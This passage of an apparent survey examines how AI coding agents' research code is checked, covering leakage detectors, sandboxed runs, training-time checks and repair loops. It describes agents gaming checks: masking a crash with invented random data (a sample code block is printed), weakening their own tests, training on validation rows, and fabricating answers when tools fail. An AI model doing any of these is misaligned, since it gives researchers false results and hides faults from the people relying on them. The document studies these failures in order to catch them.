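People wrote nearly all of this code, so the rates are a baseline for human practice, not for coding agents. The rates also measure how often code triggers a warning, not how often its conclusions are wrong. When Yang and colleagues removed leaks from some notebooks in the collection, the scores often changed little or not at all. A multi-test warning can be spurious if the researcher keeps the real test data elsewhere.

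Leaks are hard to spot by eye partly because the relevant lines of code can be far apart. On average, 293 lines separated the operation that combined rows from the place where the model used the result. The tool also stops tracking data when a program saves it to a file and loads it again. Agents often split an analysis into several scripts that pass files to one another, so the tool would miss a leak caused by a selection in one script and a split in the next.

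### Fixes that remove the warning

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brings this analysis to Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor. It still uses Yang and colleagues' detection method, and Truong and colleagues did not measure the method's accuracy again. The first version worked on plain Python files in a different editor, while the new one works on notebooks and no longer needs Docker, a program for running software in isolated containers. It also proposes repairs, either by fixed rules or by passing the problem to a language model through an assistant such as GitHub Copilot, and shows the change for the user to accept or reject.

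For overlap leakage, the rule fixes the leak by replacing the full dataset in the training call with the training part. For preprocessing leakage, it moves the split above the preprocessing. The paper's example splits a variable that the program has not yet defined, so the program would crash, making the error easy to notice.

Multi-test leakage can't be fixed by changing the code alone, because the fix requires test data that hasn't been used. The first version of *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) renamed the reused test variable and left a note asking the user to load new data. The second version inserts a call to a placeholder function, `load_test_data()`. A person will probably understand that new data is needed, but an agent told to clear all warnings could make the function load the old test file, and the analysis might then classify the old data as new.

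### Questions written in advance for a small model

Yang and colleagues' approach needs a hand-written description of every library function. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses two language models instead. A large model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads library documentation in advance and writes detection patterns. Each pattern contains a yes-or-no question about one fault, links to the documentation, and at least three faulty and three correct examples for testing the question. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then uses these questions to check the user's code on a single workstation graphics card. Checking a file against all 66 patterns takes one to three minutes, and the code never leaves the machine.

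The question used to detect one kind of preprocessing leakage is whether the program computes statistics, such as a mean or a maximum, from data that include test samples. Its exceptions include code "with comments stating this is intentional". This exception reduces false alarms when people write the comments, but it's a poor rule for coding agents because they comment their own code freely and could exempt a leak by accident.

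On the examples written for the patterns, scicode-lint was right 97.7% of the time. It did much less well on other code:

| Code examined | Who judged the findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted faults | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 85% |
| Labelled notebooks: preprocessing leakage | People | 65% | 100% |
| Labelled notebooks: multi-test leakage | People | 80% | 18% |
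| Labelled notebooks: overlap leakage | People | – | 0% |
| Code from 38 papers, used to refine the patterns | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | Not measured |
| Code from 35 other papers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | Not measured |

The labelled notebooks come from Yang and colleagues, so their tool can be roughly compared with scicode-lint. Their tool reported preprocessing leakage in 15 notebooks, with almost no false alarms, while the hand labels identified it in 20. scicode-lint found all the cases, but about a third of its alarms were false. For preprocessing leakage, it would make sense to run both tools and have a person check scicode-lint's extra findings. For the other two forms of leakage, Yang and colleagues' tool is clearly better.

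The figures for published papers also cover many kinds of faults unrelated to leakage. In the first set of papers, the most severe category, which includes leakage, produced 21 findings, of which the judging model confirmed only five. Three rounds of refining the patterns reduced false alarms from 408 to 45, but also reduced valid findings from 116 to 85.

### A leakage checker inside an agent

Some agents check for leakage as they work. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google agent that builds machine-learning models for competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants predict withheld outcomes for test rows. Before each script runs, the system extracts the block that prepares the data and gives it to a separate checking agent. If the checker finds leakage, it rewrites the block, and the system puts the new version back into the script. In one case, the script had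 filled in missing ages with the median age across the training and test rows, and the checker changed it to use only the training rows.

The paper illustrates the need for the checker with a competition about passengers on a fictional spaceship. Without the checker, the agent built new input columns from the outcome it was supposed to predict. As the agent refined its solution, accuracy rose from 0.8188 to 0.8677 on the validation data but fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343 on the test data. Because leaks raise the validation score, an agent that keeps every change that raises this score will tend to keep leaks.

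The comparison covers one competition and has no matching run with the checker switched on. It shows the damage an unchecked leak can do, but not how many leaks the checker catches or how often it breaks correct code. The checker also examines only the block that the system extracts, so it would miss a leak further down the script.

### Leaks that the code does not contain

None of these tools checks the data itself. Suppose the admissions file includes patients who have been in hospital more than once. The script splits by admission, with three quarters of the rows for training, so a patient with two admissions has a 37.5% chance (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) of appearing on both sides of the split. A flexible model could then recognise patients instead of learning what prolongs a stay. Splitting by patient number is the usual remedy, but it fails if two hospitals gave the same person different numbers.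 The code is the same whether or not the numbers are consistent. A search for identical rows would also miss the repeated patient, because the two admissions have different measurements.

A column may also contain information from after the outcome. If one of the 200 measurements were the number of meals served, it would predict length of stay very well but would not yet be known on the day of admission. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), a list from a data-science fellowship, calls such timing problems the most common source of leakage. It notes that perfect performance often reveals a stand-in for the outcome. A weaker stand-in would look like a good predictor. AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts yearly salary from monthly salary. They conclude that catching this requires an understanding of the problem, which their tool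 lacks.

Data can also leak before the agent's code runs. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) had to repair scripts in MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions, because they leaked data or correct answers when preparing some of the tasks. An agent could write faultless code for such a task and still get an inflated score.

With pretrained models, the leak may be in the model's weights. If a language model was trained on the test cases, a script that loads it and scores it on those cases will look correct, so researchers have to probe the model itself. *SrDetection* (2026) does this for code by comparing a model's behaviour on a snippet with its behaviour on rewritten versions that do the same thing, on the reasoning that memorisation favours the original wording. Keung and Yu (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, judge from the code that a model generates, including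 how similar it is to the benchmark's solution and whether it works. Both methods estimate how likely it is that a sample was in the model's training data, and both address coding benchmarks, so they would need adapting for patient records.

### Hundreds of attempts on one validation set

An agent can try hundreds of variants overnight and hand over only the best script, which contains one model and one evaluation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot detect repeated evaluations that are no longer in the final notebook.

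Picking the best of many variants by validation score inflates that score, and the inflation is larger when the validation set is small. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n validation rows has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Among 200 equally good variants whose errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.75 standard errors too high. With p = 0.8, this is 1.6 percentage points for 5,000 rows and 7.8 points for 200. Variants of one program make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation should be smaller.

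Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether agents based on Claude Opus overfit to a validation set when they are scored on it repeatedly. The agents worked on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. They received a validation score after each attempt but could not see the validation rows. On all eight datasets, the validation score stayed close to the score on a separate set that the agents never used. The agents did equally well when they learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best.

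This second arrangement allows a guarantee, because so little information about the validation data reaches the agent. With at most 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to a seventh improvement. If N is the number of histories, then with probability at least 1 − δ the validation error is within

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of the true error. Dividing a total δ of 0.05 equally among seven improvements gives a margin of 4.7 points for 5,000 rows. For 200 rows the same formula gives 23 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, so their reassuring result may not carry over to a clinical study with a few hundred patients.

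Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation rows and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Often the agents had trained on the validation rows, which is overlap leakage and would be visible in the code. To expose it without reading the code, the researchers described each strategy in at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and had a fresh agent rebuild the model without the validation data. The fresh agent failed to match the score at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, and at only six of the other 64.

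*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of taking scoring away from agents. The system, from Meta, splits the data once, hides the answers, and scores every solution in a separate container. It uses one hidden set to guide the search and another to pick the final solution. On 30 Kaggle competitions, the full system reached an average percentile rank of 71.8 on the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents scored themselves on splits they chose, the averages were 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of search brought no gain.

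Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame unreliable scoring for most of this gap, since lucky splits and bugs in the agents' evaluation code made poor solutions rank highly. In some runs, a bug gave a solution a perfect validation score regardless of the data, and no later solution could replace it. Choosing the final solution by its score on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as using data kept out of the search, which suggests that the agents had not overfitted to the search data. Hiding the answers therefore protects against several faults, but it depends on the first split being made correctly. If data from the same patient is on both sides of the split, the hidden score is inflated too.

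## What a sandboxed run shows

A sandbox protects the host computer from code that nobody has read, which might delete files or send data elsewhere. It can also produce a trustworthy record of which code ran, with which software and data, and what it output. Scientific claims depend on this record, though security engineers care mostly about the protection.

### Fixing the software

The record starts with a fixed software image, which is a saved copy of an operating system and its installed packages. Every run uses the same copy, so a library update can't change the result between runs.

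Without an image, the next user depends on the agent's own list of packages. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) tested such lists in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*. They gave 100 programming tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini agent, and asked them to list every package and version their code needed. They then ran each project on a freshly reset machine with only the listed packages installed. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

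Missing packages caused only about a tenth of the failures. Most came from faults in the code, such as bad syntax, wrong file paths and variables used before they had a value. The tasks cover general software, including web servers and database applications, so the Python rate is the closest to research code. Even that rate is probably out of date, because the agents date from 2025. A project counted as a success if it ran, whether or not its output was right. The finding about hidden dependencies should hold for longer. Projects typically declared three packages but loaded 37 on average, because packages depend on other packages. An image fixes the versions of all of them, including those missing from a list of three.

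### AutoResearchClaw's execution stage

AutoResearchClaw's static checks block calls that start other programs or delete directories, and modules that open network connections. They also look for scores typed into the code and for identical ablations. An ablation is a version of a method with one component removed, which researchers run to measure what that component contributes. If an agent accidentally gives the full and ablated versions the same code, their results match and the component appears to make no difference.

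Liu and colleagues then run each experiment in a new Docker container, which they delete afterwards. The code runs without administrator rights, with at most 8 GB of memory and a default time limit of five to ten minutes. Common datasets are available as read-only files, so a program can't alter its own input. The container has network access while it installs packages and fetches data, but loses it before the experiment begins. The code therefore can't send results out or download an answer instead of computing it. A full record would also need a checksum of the downloaded data, because the file at a given web address may change.

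An agent with a ten-minute time limit may use fewer rows of data or repetitions than the question needs. AutoResearchClaw tells its agent to run every condition once before repeating any, so that the conditions can still be compared if the run hits the limit. The choice of sandbox image also affects what an agent can test. On 17 physics and biology tasks, two competing systems produced no valid output because they could not install the specialised software, which AutoResearchClaw's agents had from the start.

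The last part is a measuring harness, a read-only module that records the experiment's scores. The generated code can't redefine it. But if the code computes a score itself, the harness records whatever value the code passes to it. With the hospital-stay script, it would store the mean squared error from the faulty subtraction. Meta's AIRA2 gives stronger protection because it computes the score outside the agent's code.

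### Executed, compiled or linted

Some sandboxes can run only certain languages. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an open-source research assistant that a group can run on its own computers. Munin executes Python in a sandbox with a fixed image, no network, a single writable directory and limits on memory, processes and time. The sandbox is active from the first import, because importing a Python module runs code. For other languages, Munin uses the strongest static check it has. It labels every result with the type of check used.

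| Label | What Munin does | Faults that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Linted | Parses R code and searches it for suspicious patterns | A column that does not exist; any failure during the run |
| Compiled | Checks the syntax and all types of C++ code | A missing file; an index beyond the end of an array |
| Executed | Runs Python code to the end | The wrong variable, formula or unit |

Without the label, a user could easily assume that Munin had run an R script when it had only examined the code. The programming language determines which check Munin uses, and the model cannot change it. Fischer and colleagues designed it this way because a model that could decide whether its code needed running would have an incentive to pick whichever answer took the least work.

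Munin returns the figure with its data and the exact script that ran. Fischer and colleagues state that running the code does not verify the result, and leave the final check to the user. The figure makes this check easier, since a reversed trend is easier to notice in a plot than a wrong number in a paragraph.

*iML* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how much running the code helps a system that writes machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions. The system runs the data-preparation code as soon as an agent has written it, and compares the shapes and types of the output with what the modelling code expects. On 20 competitions, 80% of the full system's submissions scored above the median human entrant, compared with 45% for a version that had a language model read the code instead of running it.

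The share of valid submissions fell much less, from 90% to 80%, so most of the loss came from programs that still produced a valid file but predicted badly. Le and colleagues attribute the loss to untested assumptions about the data, such as expecting columns that do not exist. The difference is about seven competitions, and the comparison used only one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. iML's repairs also start from the errors that execution produces, so the comparison measures the combined effect of execution and repair.

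Le and colleagues accept that execution can't prove everything about what a program means, and one of their examples illustrates this. They print simplified code from a successful program that predicts how quickly pets find a home. The program has preprocessing leakage, because it scales its numeric columns using all the labelled rows before setting a fifth of those rows aside for validation. The leakage is mild, since a column's mean and spread reveal little about any single row, but no execution check would report a more serious case either.

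### What exit code 0 proves

Python returns exit code 0 if the script reaches its last line or stops itself without reporting a failure, and 1 if an error stops it. If a container runs out of memory, the operating system usually kills the program, and the exit code is a different non-zero number. Exit code 0 from a sandboxed run therefore shows that this version of the code, with these data and this software, finished normally within the sandbox's limits.

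A script can return an exit code of 0 without running every line. If the data file contains only adults, a fault in a branch for patients under 18 stays hidden. A script can also return 0 after an error if it catches the error, substitutes a default value and continues. Sometimes the exit code comes from a different program. In Bash, `python analysis.py | tee log.txt` saves the script's output to a file and by default returns the exit code of `tee`, so the command returns 0 even if the analysis crashed.

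In one AutoResearchClaw run, everything worked but the result was useless. The system compared eight ways of cross-validating models on small samples and measured a bias of exactly zero for all eight. The paper's numbers passed the check against the registry because the zeros were real measurements. In a second run, a person told the system to check whether the methods produced different outcomes, and that run found differences. AutoResearchClaw's instructions do ask for a short pilot run that warns if all conditions score the same. This check is sensible for any comparison, but it would miss a fault that affects the conditions unequally.

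A clean run is weak evidence that code is correct. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) inserted 17 kinds of silent bug, such as a layer that the program never uses or a learning rate of zero, into 103 working neural networks. A smoke test, which checks that one training step runs and produces a finite loss, caught 3% of the bugs. On another 191 networks it caught practically none. The bugs were artificial and chosen because they don't crash, so these results don't measure how often such bugs occur in real code.

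### Hours recorded as days

Defect 4 in the hospital-stay script, where one hospital records stays in hours and the others in days, passes all of these checks. The column contains valid numbers, the model fits, and the script exits with code 0.

The effect can be large. Suppose ten hospitals contribute the same number of admissions, and stays at each average 5 days with a standard deviation of 4. The hospital that uses hours then appears to have an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 96. The variance of the whole column is

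0.9 × 4² + 0.1 × 96² + 0.9 × 0.1 × (120 − 5)² ≈ 14 + 922 + 1,190 = 2,126.

Real differences among patients at the nine other hospitals contribute 14 to the variance, less than 1% of the total. The gap between the two units contributes 1,190, or 56%. A model could therefore explain 56% of the variance just by identifying the tenth hospital, perhaps from a measurement that its laboratory reports differently. After someone repairs the subtraction in defect 2, this would look like a respectable result.

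Two assertions, placed just after the script loads the file, can expose the problem:

```python
assert data["stay"].between(0, 60).all(), "stay outside 0-60 days"

medians = data.groupby("hospital")["stay"].median()
assert medians.max() < 5 * medians.min(), medians
```

The range check stops the script at a three-day stay recorded in hours as 72, but accepts a two-day stay recorded as 48. It works here because a hospital with an average stay of five days will have many values above 60. Choosing the limit is difficult because some patients stay for three months, but a limit of 365 would accept every stay of up to 15 days recorded in hours.

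The comparison between hospitals needs no such limit, and the tenth hospital stands out by a factor of about 24. A rehabilitation clinic might also legitimately exceed a factor of five, so someone has to check why the assertion failed. If every hospital recorded hours, the medians would agree and only the range check could catch the error. Both assertions depend on knowing that the column should be in days and how long people usually stay in hospital, which is not in the code. An agent may well know this, but it has to think to use it.

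### Invalid numbers and invalid memory

Some run-time checks need no knowledge of the subject. If a NumPy program divides one array of zeros by another, it prints a warning, fills the result with NaN ("not a number") and continues. The setting `np.seterr(divide="raise", invalid="raise")` turns the warning into an error that stops the run. It is best to look for NaN early, because pandas leaves such values out when it computes a mean, so a column with half its values invalid still gives a plausible average.

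A C++ program that reads past the end of an array may keep running and use whatever number lies next to the array in memory. Sanitizers are compiler options that add checks to memory accesses and some arithmetic, and report such errors during the run.

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran two sanitizers on C++ solutions to programming-contest tasks. The sanitizers reported errors in 9.3% of the compiled programs written by three open-weight language models and in 2.6% of those written by people. The models' programs also failed more tests, but even after adjustment for this, their odds of an error were about twice those of the human-written programs. Cppcheck, a widely used static checker, had shown no such gap. In one program, a counter exceeded the largest whole number its type can hold, but only in tests with large inputs.

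Even among programs that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged these errors in 14 of the 764 written by the models and 27 of the 748 written by people. The models are much weaker than those behind current coding agents, and contest programs are short, so these rates probably don't apply to research code.

A sanitizer checks only the operations that a run reaches, on that run's inputs. It also accepts any access to memory that the program is allowed to use. Geoffrey Chang's conversion program swapped two amplitudes that both existed, so a sanitizer would not have reported the swap.

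### Testing a network on one batch

Training a neural network takes a long time, so researchers want to find silent errors near the start. Gwardys's tool, torchtest2, runs up to 18 checks on a single batch of data, usually in about a second. One check replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other examples stay the same. If they change, the network is mixing information between examples.

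This check found a real bug in GCViT, an image model in a widely used library. The model's code assigned information from one image to parts of another, so its prediction for an image depended on which other images were in the batch. On the 191 networks Gwardys held out, the tool detected 78% of the inserted bugs. It also flagged 11 of the unmodified networks, a count that includes false alarms, irrelevant alarms and real faults.

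Another check trains the network on one batch and passes only if the loss falls to a tenth of its starting value. It should expose defect 2 if someone uses the same subtraction to train a network, because the loss then can't fall below the variance of the targets. If stays average 5 days with a standard deviation of 4, and the first predictions are near zero, the loss starts at about 41 and can't go below 16.

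The tool does much worse on bugs that other people have reported. Of 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, only three were of a kind it could detect. The rest included crashes, as well as silent bugs in preparing data and calculating scores, which a test of the network alone misses.

### Rules inferred from healthy training runs

Some errors appear only during training. In 2022 a group led by the company Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 graphics processors. The software split most layers across processors but kept full copies of a few small ones, which should have remained identical. A bug in a library limited the size of updates to those layers on the first processor only, so the copies gradually diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed the error for ten days.

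Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built TrainCheck to catch errors of this kind. It works in five steps:

1. It records function calls and the state of the model during a healthy run, such as an official example program.
2. It proposes rules from five templates. One template requires two variables to stay equal, and another requires certain calls to occur in a fixed order.
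3. It sorts the recorded cases into those where a proposed rule holds and those where it does not.
4. It searches for a condition that separates the two groups, and discards the rule if it finds none.
5. It checks the remaining rules continuously during a new training run.

For BLOOM, the proposed rule is that weights should be equal on all processors. In the healthy run, this fails for most layers because the software has split them between processors. The rule holds for the layers that are not split, so TrainCheck applies it only to those. A small run on two processors was enough to infer this rule. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, it first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

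TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors that had been reproduced for the test, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Tools that monitor the loss, accuracy and size of the updates detected two of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely. Shape rules from PyTea and a similar tool detected one. TrainCheck also helped to find six previously undiagnosed bugs.

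The weak result for loss curves matters because researchers rely on them so much. *TTrace* (2025) also reports that programs with silent bugs can produce loss curves similar to a correct program's. It instead compares intermediate values with those from a trusted reference program, allowing for rounding. This is a stronger check than an inferred rule, but new research often lacks a reference program.

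Six of the 20 errors came from a larger collection of 88 silent training errors. Jiang and colleagues traced about a third of those 88 to the user's own code and another third to software frameworks such as PyTorch. An agent can therefore write a correct program and still get a wrong result because of an error in a library, which is another reason to record the exact library versions.

TrainCheck missed two errors, both outside what it tracks. In one, the program miscalculated the number of training steps and stopped early, although each step was correct. In the other, the model was trained properly, but a function saved it incorrectly. TrainCheck tracks the model and the component that updates it, but not ordinary variables. It also stores a short fingerprint of each array instead of its values, so it can check whether two arrays are equal but not whether their numbers are plausible.

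A neural-network version of the hospital-stay script could therefore pass both TrainCheck and torchtest2 with defects 3 and 4 still in it. The script would choose its measurements using the test patients before training began, and the training itself would be correct. The column that mixes hours and days would reach the network as ordinary numbers.

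## How repair loops fix code and how they hide faults

When a check or a run fails, the coding agent enters a repair loop. Systems differ in the details, but the basic procedure is the same:

1. **Check or run.** The system examines the code with static analysis or runs it in a sandbox.
2. **Capture the error.** It saves the exit code, the printed output and the traceback, which lists the function calls in progress when the program stopped.
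3. **Locate the fault.** The agent works out which part of the code caused the failure.
4. **Make a targeted edit.** The agent replaces the faulty passage and leaves the rest of the file alone.
5. **Rerun.** The system repeats step 1 on the new version.
6. **Stop.** The loop ends if the new version passes or the agent has used up its attempts. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Step 3 can be hard because the line that crashes may not contain the fault. If a loading script drops a column by mistake, the crash may come much later, in the code that fits the model. Le and colleagues explain that iML helps to find the source by checking types and shapes between data preparation and modelling. If the prepared data fail this check, the fault is in the preparation. If they pass and the modelling code still crashes, the fault is probably in the modelling code. The agent can also search the web, which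 helps when a library has changed since the agent's language model was trained.

None of the six steps tests whether the final result is right. The loop ends when the failure disappears, so an agent can end it either by fixing the fault or by masking it, which means removing the visible failure while leaving the fault in place.

### One crash, two repairs

Defect 1 in the hospital-stay script, the call to the invented method `remove_missing`, shows the difference. It stops the script with an exception of the type `AttributeError`. The correct repair changes one line:

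```python
data = data.dropna()
```

A masked repair catches the exception and carries on with invented data:

```python
try:
    data = data.remove_missing()
except AttributeError:
    # Use representative data if cleaning is unavailable
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    columns = data.columns.drop("hospital")
    values = rng.normal(5, 4, size=(len(data), len(columns)))
    data = pd.DataFrame(values, columns=columns)
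    data["hospital"] = "A"
```

The method doesn't exist, so the script always takes the second branch. It keeps the real file's column names and number of rows but replaces everything else with random numbers. It then selects 20 columns, fits a model, prints a mean squared error and exits with code 0.

A researcher who saw only the two outputs would probably trust the masked script over the correctly repaired one, because its number is more believable. The masked script's invented stays have a standard deviation of 4 days, so with defect 2 still in place it prints a value somewhat above 16. If one hospital in ten records hours, as in the earlier example, the correctly repaired script prints more than 2,000.

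A type checker with declarations for pandas would expose this edit, because it still reports the invented method inside the `try` block. This is a good reason to repeat the static checks, as well as the run, after every edit. An agent could still get past the type checker by deleting the call and keeping the random numbers. A metamorphic test is harder to evade. Doubling every stay in the input file should make the mean squared error four times as large, but the masked script prints the same number as before.

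Less drastic edits can also change the analysis. Replacing the invented method with `data.fillna(0)` clears the error and keeps the real data, but it turns every missing value into zero, so the script treats any patient with a missing length of stay as having left on arrival.

### Targeted edits and full rewrites

A targeted edit in step 4 takes less text than rewriting the whole file, it can't change code outside the edited passage, and a person can review it in seconds. When an agent rewrites 300 lines to fix one, it may also alter a constant or a filter elsewhere, and a rerun won't reveal that if the new version still finishes.

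*RepLLM* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds the software behind computer-networking papers and restricts how its agent makes targeted edits. The agent states the text to replace and the new text, and the system applies the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Without this rule, an edit meant for one function could change a similar line in another. The system applies several edits to one file together or not at all, so it can't leave a repair half-finished. Li and colleagues use line-level edits in DeepCode for much the same reason, through an interface modelled on the one code editors use.

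If an agent misquotes the text it wants to replace, its edit is rejected, and the agent may repeat the mistake until the loop runs out of attempts. When Jiang and colleagues removed the structured plans that RepLLM writes before coding, repairs inserted prose into source files, and after repeated failures the finished program lacked its core algorithms.

The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from Le and colleagues, who tested a version of iML that wrote data preparation and modelling as a single script, so the agent could no longer repair either part separately. Valid submissions fell from 90% to 80%, and submissions above the median human entrant fell from 80% to 50%. This supports keeping repairs local, but the single-script version also wrote its first draft differently, which may account for some of the drop. A direct comparison would give both methods the same faulty programs.

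Other faults cannot be fixed by any local edit. If the plan for a program assigns a task to the wrong module, the agent may patch one symptom after another. RepLLM settles its overall design before it writes any code, and Jiang and colleagues want a later version to revisit the design when the same errors recur.

### When a loop should stop

Munin, the research assistant that Fischer and colleagues built, allows three attempts but stops at once if an error signature repeats. The signature combines the exception type with the last traceback entry, and Fischer and colleagues regard a repeat as a sign that the model is stuck.

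This rule is sensible and adds little overhead, but it could occasionally stop a loop that is making progress. Suppose a script refers to two pandas columns that don't exist. The agent corrects the first name, and the script then fails on the second. Both failures can raise the same type of exception at the same line inside pandas, so they would have the same signature.

RepLLM allows up to three rounds of reading the code against the paper and five rounds of running it. Jiang and colleagues chose low limits to stop unproductive cycles, accepting that the system will abandon some bugs it could have fixed. When a step gets stuck, RepLLM skips it and continues with the rest of the pipeline. Skipping makes sense when a person will correct the output, but it's risky in an unattended analysis because later steps may run on incomplete input.

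DeepCode starts with a static pass, in which one agent looks for missing or empty files and poor code and another fixes them. It then runs the program in a sandbox, using test data and test files that it generates itself, and repairs the program until a run succeeds or the loop reaches its iteration limit. Munin instead keeps tests written by the model out of its repair loop, because an agent that writes its own tests can pass by weakening them. Models do sometimes alter tests to make their code pass.

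The limit matters less if the agent can end the loop by reporting failure. In the system described in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026), agents are told that they will not be penalised for doing so. By default, they can submit a new analysis tool for review up to five times. In one test run, a reviewing model rejected all five submissions, objecting to problems such as the reuse of old output files. The system reported that it lacked the tool and delivered eight of the 14 quantities it was supposed to measure. The number of objections had fallen from four to two by the fifth submission, so a sixth might have passed, but none of the eight reported values depended on the rejected tool.

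### How gains fall off with more rounds

Le and colleagues varied the number of repair rounds iML could use on 20 Kaggle competitions. The table omits the budgets of three and five rounds, which they report only in a graph.

| Maximum repair rounds | Valid submissions | Above the median human entrant | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | – |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 45% |
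| 20 | 90% | No further gain reported | 45% |

The first round added 20 percentage points to the rate of valid submissions. The next nine added 30 points in total, and the last ten added none, although they increased the average running time by 13%. According to Le and colleagues, the first round mostly fixes syntax errors and outdated library calls, while later rounds fix problems such as mismatched shapes and faulty data transformations. With 20 competitions, each one accounts for five points, so the exact round at which the gains stop is uncertain.

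These results also suggest that the repairs didn't mostly hide faults. The share of valid submissions that beat the median rose from 25 out of 40 to 80 out of 90. Kaggle scores submissions against answers that the agent can't see, so programs with hidden faults should have scored badly. One likely reason for the rise is that iML builds several candidate programs and picks the one with the best validation score. More repair rounds leave more candidates to choose from, and a program that had replaced its data with random numbers would usually score too low to be picked.

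In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) tested repair loops on physics problems. Five language models wrote programs to solve each problem with a quantum algorithm, and a conventional solver supplied the right answer. The loop ended only when the program's answer matched the solver's within a tolerance, or after ten turns. There were five problem types with four versions each, and the researchers ran each version ten times for every combination of model and feedback type. The table gives the average share of runs that had succeeded by each turn.

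| Problem | After 1 turn | After 5 turns | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a network into two parts (MaxCut) | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Magnetic spins in an external field | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| Energy of a hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Particles and fields in one dimension (Schwinger model) | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Interacting electrons on a lattice (Fermi–Hubbard model) | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

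For the first three problems, most of the gain came within five turns. The last two hardly improved, and on the hardest problem the second five turns helped more than the first five. The models date from August 2025 to February 2026, so current ones would probably score higher. Repair helped a lot where the translation into a quantum algorithm was fairly direct and little where it needed several difficult steps, and this difference is more informative than the rates themselves.

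### Errors that resist feedback

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the quantum study, mostly ran out of time on the hardest problem. On the other four, its most common failure was a program that ran but printed a wrong number. It rarely failed because of invalid code.

The Schwinger model problem illustrates the risk of using a repair loop without a reference solver. GPT-5.2 made 670 failed attempts at it, and about 478 of them (71.3%) ended with a wrong number. GPT-5.2 had 80 runs, each of which stopped at the first correct answer, so it produced at most 80 correct programs. Among programs that finished, wrong ones therefore outnumbered correct ones by at least about six to one. An ordinary repair loop stops at the first program that executes without errors, so it would have accepted nearly all of the wrong programs that finished first in their runs.

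Baresi and colleagues also tested whether showing the model the expected answer helps, and found no significant difference. They conclude that developers without a reference may still obtain correct programs after a few rounds. The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because both versions used the reference solver to determine when to stop. Each request for another attempt therefore indicated that the model's last number was wrong, which a developer without a reference has no way to know.

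DeepCode's loop fixes much simpler errors. Li and colleagues found that it mainly corrected misspelt variable names, missing packages and wrong command-line arguments. On three machine-learning papers, its checking and repair phase raised scores from 0.69–0.81 to 0.73–0.84. A language model assigned these scores by reading the code, so they don't show whether the repaired programs reproduced the papers' results.

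RepLLM better shows the work that remains after repair. It rebuilt seven networking systems, and all seven programs ran and loaded their datasets, but people then spent 23 to 93 minutes on each to reproduce the published results. One 76-minute session changed 1,535 lines, while the longest changed only 53, which suggests that finding out what to change can be much of the work. Most changes added details that the papers had left out, such as scripts for analysing performance, and only a few corrected code that contradicted the paper.

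Jiang and colleagues also switched off each of RepLLM's two repair stages for one paper, on finding configuration mistakes in network devices. Without the stage that runs the code, the program failed on practical problems such as a missing software image. Without the stage that compares the code with the paper, the program ran but matched some traffic rules imprecisely and missed conflicts between devices. These last errors are silent, so running the code did not trigger a repair.

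Incomplete data can cause the same problem. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, whether or not the agent had any sign that something was amiss. The result depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool did | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Admitted failure or no answer |
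|---|---|---|---|
| Returned part of the data without an error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Refused access to the file | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, with no message that rows were missing. The hospital-stay script would also use incomplete data without warning if a download stopped halfway and left a shorter but readable file.

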